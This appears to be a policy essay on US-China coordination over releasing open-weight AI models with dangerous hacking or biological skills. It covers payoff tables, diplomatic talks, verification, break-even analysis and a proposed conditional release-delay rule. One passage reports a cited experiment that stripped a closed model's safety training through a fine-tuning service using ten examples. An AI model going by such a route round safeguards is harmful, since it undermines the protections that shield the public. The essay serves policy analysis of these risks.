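A US limit on publishing models with a dangerous skill works only until a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent, and a Chinese limit would work only until a US developer did. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the other to set a limit first, and while both wait, developers in both countries can keep publishing such models.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere (Hall, 2026, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*). His objection is strong if only one country observes a limit, but much weaker if both the United States and China do, because American and Chinese companies make most of the world's best models.

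### When restraint pays

Suppose an American developer and a Chinese one each have a model with the same dangerous skill, and each government decides whether to let its developer publish the model. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

- If either model is public, misuse costs each country 6. A second model adds nothing, because criminals already have the first.
- A country gains 4 in users and influence if it publishes alone, and 1 if both publish.
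- A country that holds back while the other publishes loses 1 as users leave.

Each cell gives the American result first, then the Chinese one.

| | China holds back | China publishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −7, −2 |
| **US publishes** | −2, −7 | −5, −5 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. But if China publishes, the United States loses 7 by holding back and only 5 by publishing, so it would publish too. China faces the same choice. Each side will hold back only if it is confident that the other will, and an agreement can give them that confidence because neither side gains by breaking it.

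Now suppose Chinese officials expect misuse to cost China only 2, while everything else stays the same.

| | China holds back | China publishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −7, +2 |
| **US publishes** | −2, −3 | −5, −1 |

China now does better by publishing, whatever the United States does. If the United States responds by publishing too, China gets −1, less than if both had held back. An agreement could still benefit both countries, but China would be tempted to break it.

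How tempted China is to break a limit by publishing a model depends on how quickly the United States responds. China gains at a rate of 2 a year while it is alone and loses at a rate of 1 a year once the Americans follow, so over one year it comes out ahead only if they take more than four months. An American company with a finished closed model could publish it within days, but Beijing knows that a company that makes its money selling access to that model may refuse.

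In this example, China gains from publishing alone whenever the users and influence it wins are worth more than the harm it expects to suffer from misuse. Whether that is true probably depends on the danger. Few customers want help making a pathogen, and an epidemic would cross borders, so the first table seems to fit biological weapons better. Hacking ability comes with the programming skill that customers want, so the second table is more likely to apply to hacking.

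### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first round took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States.

Xi then visited Washington. He told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. The leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for their governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps important.

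*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published about the deal, and neither passage mentions releasing model weights. The two governments also use different names for the talks. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had adopted it. The Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue". The name matters little, but the same officials would have to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability.

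On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the closest the talks have publicly come to open weights. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary didn't list that topic. A week after Bessent spoke, the governments still hadn't announced a date for the next exchange, who would staff the incident channel, or what would count as an incident.

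Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, with Vladimir Putin. US officials had expected the talks with Xi to focus on last year's trade agreement, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). The three leaders issued a declaration on matters such as UN reform, oil supplies and nuclear risks. *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin* (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026) described the declaration as more symbolic than substantive. The meeting brought no new agreement on advanced technology, according to *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026). It is unclear whether the separate AI exchange due in November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

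China has also created its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that the founding agreement aims for beneficial, safe and fair AI. Cheung and Wang compare the organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to finance development, except that the new organization mainly offers access to models. So far it looks more like a way to spread Chinese models than a place to negotiate limits on them.

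China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, but is also willing to keep talking to Washington directly, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Washington would be unlikely to negotiate at the United Nations. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Direct talks are therefore the most promising route.

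### Whether Beijing would want a limit

Distrust is the most obvious obstacle. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would keep tightening its controls on China. The US government restricts China's access to chips and accuses Chinese developers of theft, so if it proposed limits on open weights, Chinese officials could easily suspect that the proposal was really meant to protect American companies from cheap competition. Trump has doubts too, and said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

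The two governments also understand security differently. Webster points out that Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security. According to Cheung and Wang, official Chinese thinking also includes economic development and independence from foreign suppliers in security. Open weights help with both, because a Chinese bank or ministry can run a model offline on secret data and nobody abroad can cut it off. But Beijing could arrange for these institutions to have their own copies of the weights without letting everyone else download the model.

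A harder problem is that China may expect little harm from its own releases. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with a downloaded model, and that the United States has enough but already has better models. Webster thinks China is already very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, so new models would change the form of that threat more than its size. He also doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. If these judgements are right, the second table describes China's situation.

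They are less convincing about criminals. Whoever broke into South Korean banks this autumn could have used the same tools against banks in Shanghai. Criminals and terrorists are also harder to deter than governments, which have to fear retaliation. So Washington and Beijing share an interest in keeping some abilities away from people neither controls, and Xi's remark about misuse suggests he sees this too.

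An agreement would be easier for China to accept if it banned particular AI skills without restricting the open release of models. Moonshot could then keep publishing its best general models, as long as they lacked the banned skills.

### Forms short of a treaty

Shared testing is the easiest place to start. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports. Published models are well suited to this because CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each download GLM-5.3 and Amazon's Ergo, run the same hacking test, and compare scores without revealing secrets.

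The two governments' test results would probably disagree at first. Wrong settings can ruin a test, as they did at first with GLM-5.3 in Japan, and it would be better to find such mistakes before a company's permission to publish depends on a score. Biological tests need more care because their questions can point towards dangerous methods, so the two governments might share only whether a model had passed an agreed level. Dario Amodei has called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, which would need some arrangement like this to cover Chinese developers.

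Notice before release would require more of both sides. Each government could tell the other, say, 30 days before one of its developers published a model that would become the best open one at a listed skill, giving defenders in both countries time to prepare. China is better placed to do this because, at least until the final list takes effect, companies there must already register exports of the AI technologies that the commerce ministry has proposed to control. Washington's voluntary review leaves out open models. Companies won't want a rival's government to know their plans, so the notice could be limited to the skill and the date.

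The two governments could also agree on a list of capabilities and not let their developers publish models that have them. The Chinese scholar Huang Li has listed biological, chemical and hacking dangers that overlap with those American companies and CAISI already test for. Each entry would need a test and a maximum score. If an entry were only "dangerous hacking ability", Washington could claim that the next GLM model broke the agreement and Beijing could deny it. The maximum for hacking would have to start at about GLM-5.3's level, because that model is already public.

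China and the United States could do this without a treaty. China could add the list to its export catalogue, the United States could pass a law on publication, and each could announce that it would keep its rule as long as the other did. Kratsios's objection to global governance would have little force against a law that Congress could repeal at any time. Each country could make its limit on help with hacking fully conditional, but should keep its limit on help with mass killing even if the other dropped its own.

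Parallel rules would be easy to abandon, which matters most where one side is tempted to publish a model alone. The two governments should therefore begin with biological weapons, because both have much to fear from them and would give up few sales by limiting what models can do in that area. They could add limits on hacking once they had compared tests for a while.

### Checking whether each side complies

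A limit on releasing model weights is easier to check than arms control promises, which often require inspectors to enter a country. Publishing weights is a public act, and both governments can download the same file. If they disagreed about whether a model broke the limit, each could repeat the other's test.

A breach would be permanent because China couldn't recall published weights even if it wanted to, whereas a country that has built too many missiles can destroy them. The United States could impose sanctions or drop its own limit, which might discourage the next breach but wouldn't undo this one.

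An agreement therefore has to work before publication, when only the developer and perhaps its own government can examine the model. The other side would have to trust their test results or persuade them to let an outsider test the model. Publication would expose some false reports. If Beijing announced that a model scored 20% on an agreed test and CAISI then measured 60% on the downloaded weights, Chinese officials would have to explain the difference. CAISI could not make this check on a model that stayed closed.

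Some breaches would be hard to blame on anyone. Thieves might leak a closed model, or an outsider might train a permitted model in a banned skill. A developer might also move to a third country and publish from there, so the two governments would eventually need other countries to adopt the same list.

If weights leak, a government could use the incident channel to report the theft before the other side concluded that the government had broken its word. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model for the channel. He warns that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for sending or answering alerts, so one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

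A limit on publication wouldn't cover secret development. Either country's army could build a far more dangerous model and use it for espionage without ever releasing it. This omission makes an agreement easier to reach, since neither side would have to give up a weapon or open its data centres to inspectors. But it also means the agreement would reduce misuse by the public without slowing a military race.

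### If China closes its models first

If China stopped publishing its most capable models for its own reasons, it would give up little by accepting a shared limit. The United States might then be the one tempted to publish alone, since its developers could win the users that China had left without new models. Beijing would have more reason to ask for American restraint, and Washington could ask in return that China keep the listed skills out of public models even if its companies later reopened the rest. That promise would be valuable because China could end a voluntary closure at any time.

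## Choosing policies before the outcome is known

Officials can settle most of these policies without predicting what Chinese developers will do. In 2024 NTIA advised the government to collect evidence about open-weight models, compare it with specified thresholds, and change its approach once the risks were large enough. Because nobody knows whether Chinese releases will continue, that advice needs a few more steps:

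1. Judge what each policy would do if China's frontier stays open, partly closes or closes.
2. Adopt the policies that help in all three cases, starting with those that take longest to work.
3. Reject the policies that do harm in most cases.
4. If a policy's value depends on China, work out how likely closure has to be before the policy pays for itself.
5. If that doesn't settle the matter, write a rule that takes effect only when specific evidence appears, and give it an expiry date.

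In the partly closed case, Chinese developers withhold only models with particular dangerous skills.

### Sorting the policies

| Policy | Open | Partly closed | Closed | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer security and biological defences | Useful: new skills spread within months | Useful: older weights still circulate | Useful: slow repairs get more time | Useful in all |
| Licences and security rules for closed American weights | Useful: a theft would end the lag | Useful: a theft could release a withheld skill | Useful: thieves become a likelier source | Useful in all |
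| Testing open models, with a short head start for defenders | Useful: shows whether a US model would lead | Useful: finds skills that China withholds | Useful: a US model may have no public equal | Useful in all |
| Absolute limit on help with mass killing | Useful: a second model may be easier to use | Useful: both countries hold the skill back | Useful: no Chinese release undercuts it | Useful in all |
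| American open models for everyday work | Useful: gives businesses an alternative | Useful: keeps competition going | Useful: replaces missing supply | Useful in all |
| Keeping sensitive data off Chinese servers | Useful: protects users of Chinese apps | Useful: China may sell withheld models online | Useful: new models exist only online | Useful in all |
| Chip controls | Useful: slower training lengthens the lag | Useful: delays stronger base models | Useful: slows military work | Useful in all |
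| A list of banned skills shared with China | Useful: neither side undercuts the other | Useful: turns restraint into a promise | Useful: still applies if China reopens | Useful in all |
| Sanctions on Chinese developers | Little effect: most downloads are free | Little effect: most models stay free | Useful: customers have to pay | Useful in one |
| Year-long limit on US models that lead in hacking | Harmful: costs users and buys little time | Useful: no Chinese equal is due | Useful: no Chinese equal is due | Harmful in one |
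| Limit on general ability | Harmful: users choose Chinese models | Harmful: users choose Chinese models | Mixed: stops some misuse and much safe use | Harmful in two |
| Ban on business use of Chinese models | Harmful: raises prices, and criminals ignore it | Harmful: removes safer models too | Harmful: companies replace models that still work | Harmful in all |

A policy that is useful in all three cases may still cost more than it is worth. Nobody knows how much time chip controls gain, for example, while listing the AI models in a power company's systems is inexpensive. Biological defences should get funding first because they take years to build.

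Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes assessing each model separately and giving only vetted researchers access to the riskiest ones. This goes further than the table's split between hacking and general ability.

The year-long limit on hacking is the hardest policy to decide on, because it does harm in today's scenario but helps in the other two.

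### How likely closure has to be

Suppose Congress is considering that limit. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that China's most capable models either stay open all year or close on 1 January. All the figures are invented.

| | China stays open | China closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm the limit prevents | $100 million | $1,100 million |
| Cost to American developers and users | $300 million | $300 million |
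| Result | −$200 million | +$800 million |

If the probability of closure is *p*, the expected result in millions of dollars is 800*p* − 200(1 − *p*), or 1,000*p* − 200. That equals zero when *p* is 0.2, so the limit pays if closure is more than 20% likely. In general:

**Break-even probability = loss if China stays open ÷ (loss if China stays open + gain if China closes).**

Changing one estimate at a time gives very different answers:

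| Change | Loss if open | Gain if closed | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $200 million | $800 million | 20% |
| Harm prevented after closure doubles | $200 million | $1,900 million | About 10% |
| Harm prevented after closure halves | $200 million | $250 million | 44% |
| Cost doubles | $500 million | $500 million | 50% |
| Cost halves | $50 million | $950 million | 5% |

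The limit's cost affects the result slightly more than the harm does. While China stays open, the limit prevents little harm, so most of its cost is a loss, and a higher cost also reduces the gain after closure. If Congress could narrow the limit until it cost less than $100 million, the limit would be worth adopting whatever China did.

The evidence on closure doesn't support a precise forecast. Webster wrote in August 2026 that China had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. In December 2025 Stanford HAI saw no sign that this would change soon, but thought a major AI accident or security threat could make the government restrict open models quickly. It pointed to the crackdown on Chinese technology platforms that began in late 2020.

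An official might reasonably put the chance of closure in the coming year at between 10% and 30%. Only the decision in the table's first row, where the break-even is 20%, depends on where in that range the estimate falls. Officials would therefore learn more from better estimates of harm and cost than from further argument about Beijing's intentions.

### When a limit moves the danger elsewhere

The harm estimate should exclude misuse that would happen anyway by another route. *The open-weight paradox* argues that if a government restricts access without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules. Officials then see less of how people use AI, and the danger may be just as great.

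The paper cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. It also describes a smuggling network that moved restricted Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million in about eight months.

Both examples show people evading restrictions on products that already existed. The objection is weaker after closure, because a criminal can't download a model that nobody has published. The criminal would have to use an older model or get past the safeguards on an online service.

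According to the paper, those safeguards can also be weak. In one experiment, researchers used ten examples to remove the safety training from a closed OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI still controls that service.

Suppose 40% of the harm the limit would have prevented happens anyway by other routes. The limit then prevents $60 million of harm if China stays open and $660 million if it closes, and the break-even probability rises from 20% to 40%. A government can reduce this effect by giving legitimate users, such as security teams, supervised access to the model it is holding back, for example through a closed service.

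*The open-weight paradox* argues for putting the controls in the chips and letting developers distribute weights widely. The chips could, for instance, record large training runs. The paper acknowledges that chips without such controls would stay in use for years, so the proposal can't help with a decision about 2027.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo

A government can lift a limit on publishing model weights in a day, but it can't recall weights that are already public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues for keeping the weights of the most capable systems closed for this reason.

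Limits can also do lasting damage. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that export restrictions encourage other suppliers, who tend to stay in business after the restrictions end. It argues that the problem is worse in AI because a model with more users attracts more feedback, software and expertise.

Satellite imaging offers some evidence. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) rewrote its licensing rules for private American imaging satellites in 2020. According to its *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), there were roughly 29 foreign systems in 2006, and more than 250 had since started operating or were in planning. NOAA thought strict American rules had arguably driven some companies overseas. Foreign companies would surely have launched many of those satellites anyway, so the figures don't show how much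 business the rules drove away.

Customers can return to an American AI model more easily than a satellite company can move home. DoorDash told Congress that it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately. But if some users never come back, and this costs American developers another $100 million a year for three years after the limit ends, the total cost rises to $600 million and the break-even probability rises to 50%.

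Since both mistakes can last, officials should also consider waiting for evidence. Suppose a conditional rule in the original example costs nothing while China stays open and takes effect three months after China closes. It would capture nine months of the $800 million gain, or $600 million. An immediate limit would do better than this rule only if China is more than 50% likely to close.

Waiting is riskier if an American company might publish the dangerous model during those three months. If the chance of that is one in three, and publication would make the limit pointless, the rule's expected gain after closure falls to $400 million. An immediate limit is then better if closure is more than 33% likely. A conditional rule therefore needs a way to delay a model's release while officials check the evidence.

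### Rules that follow foreign supply

Some American regulations already depend on what foreigners can supply. Congress wrote in the U.S. Code that unilateral controls on widely available goods are generally less effective, so officials should use them only to protect specific security and foreign policy interests.

NOAA's 2020 rule puts each satellite system in one of three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** a foreign source already offers substantially the same images. The company gets only minimal conditions.
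- **Tier 2:** only other American companies offer them. The company must also obey if the government orders it to limit its imaging.
- **Tier 3:** nobody else offers them. The government can add temporary conditions designed for that system.

Tier 3 conditions last a year. The department that wants them can get two one-year extensions if it proves they are needed. After that, the Secretary of Defense or State has to personally request any further extension. When the first conditions reached three years in July 2023, NOAA removed 39 of them. It kept a few at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who has to justify them again every year. SatNews (2026) reported that NOAA was still using the tiers in July 2026.

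This approach suits AI because officials only have to determine whether an equivalent is available, not why a Chinese company withheld one.

NOAA also identified a weakness in rules that let American companies match foreign competitors but not surpass them. American companies could not sell radar satellite images finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres. If NOAA had relaxed the limit to 0.24 metres, American companies would have been "no better than tied for first place". The same objection applies to a limit on an AI model's general ability. It matters much less for a limit on exploit-writing, because the United States has little reason to want the most dangerous open model in the world.

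Export law has a slower version of this idea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* lets a company ask the Commerce Department to drop a national security control on an item because it is available abroad. The president can still keep the control for six months, but has to negotiate with the supplying country to end the supply. Negotiation can't end the supply of model weights that are already public.

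### A conditional rule for hacking

A rule for American open models could set a short delay before release now, and a longer one if Chinese developers stop releasing comparable open models. The numbers below are suggestions.

| Part | Provision |
| --- | --- |
| Models covered | American models that would become the best open model at writing exploits |
| Measure in force now | The developer waits up to 60 days while defenders use the model |
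| Trigger for a longer delay | Beijing publishes an order against releasing models with this skill, or the 120-day test below is met |
| 120-day test | Three of five named Chinese developers launch flagships better overall than the best open model at hacking, but no Chinese release raises the best open hacking score |
| Who certifies | CAISI runs the tests, UK AISI repeats them, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 21 days and publishes the evidence |
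| Measure after the trigger | The total delay can last up to 180 days |
| Expiry | Each delay ends early if an equivalent becomes public, and the whole rule lapses after two years unless Congress renews it |

A sixty-day delay would be long enough for the average repair under Project Glasswing, and the longer delay would also give slow developers enough time. The absolute limit on help with mass killing would stay separate.

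UK AISI should repeat the tests because the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also promotes American AI exports and so has an interest in finding that a model is safe to release.

Congress would probably have to pass a law to create this rule, because the voluntary federal review covers only closed models.

### How the rule could fail

Companies could game the AI rule, so CAISI should run the tests and keep some of the questions private. The National Law Review notes that the abandoned Diffusion Rule let companies decide for themselves whether a more advanced published model exempted their own.

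An American company could also pay someone abroad to train an old Chinese model to hack and publish it, which would end the delay on the company's own model. The rule would then cause the kind of release it was meant to postpone. Congress could make this illegal, though investigators might struggle to prove who paid.

The trigger could be too slow. Export officials have four months to rule on a company's claim that a foreign equivalent exists, and UK AISI has estimated the whole lag in hacking at four to seven months. The suggested AI rule could also take effect too late. If China stopped releasing its most capable models openly on 1 January 2027 without announcing it, the 120 days would end on 1 May and the Commerce Secretary could take until 22 May. An American company that finished its model on 1 March would be free to publish it on 30 April. To prevent this, the law could let CAISI extend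 a delay once, by 30 days, when two of the three developers already meet the test.

Officials could mistake one company's decision, such as Alibaba's to keep its Qwen 3.6 flagship closed, for a national trend. That decision alone would not have triggered a rule that requires three of five listed developers to close their flagships. The list should leave out ByteDance and Baidu, which already keep their best models closed. If it included them, Alibaba's decision would have brought the number of closed flagships to three and triggered the rule.

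A few months without progress could also be mistaken for closure. GLM-5.3's weights were due on 28 August 2026. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is no better than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits, and nobody publishes a model that is, 120 days will have passed without progress by 26 December, even though China's most capable models are clearly open. The requirement for three developers makes this kind of false alarm less likely.

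Finally, temporary limits tend to last. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) created a class of export controls that lapse after a year unless officials extend or replace them. Officials imposed one on software that analyses satellite images in January 2020 and extended it twice, to three years in all, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). Rules without an expiry date can become badly outdated. In May 2026 the procedure for foreign equivalents still listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as "controlled countries" alongside Russia, although all three joined NATO in 2004.

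NOAA removed most of its temporary conditions on time, probably because a cabinet secretary had to ask personally to keep them. The AI rule should likewise end a delay automatically unless officials justify extending it.

Officials should also be able to tighten the rule again. Under NOAA's *Tier Categorization*, they can move a satellite system only to a looser tier, even if the foreign supplier later disappears. An AI rule built that way would stay loose because of models China had published years before, even after China stopped releasing its most capable models openly. Export law lets officials revise a finding in either direction, and the AI rule should let them do the same for models that nobody has published yet.
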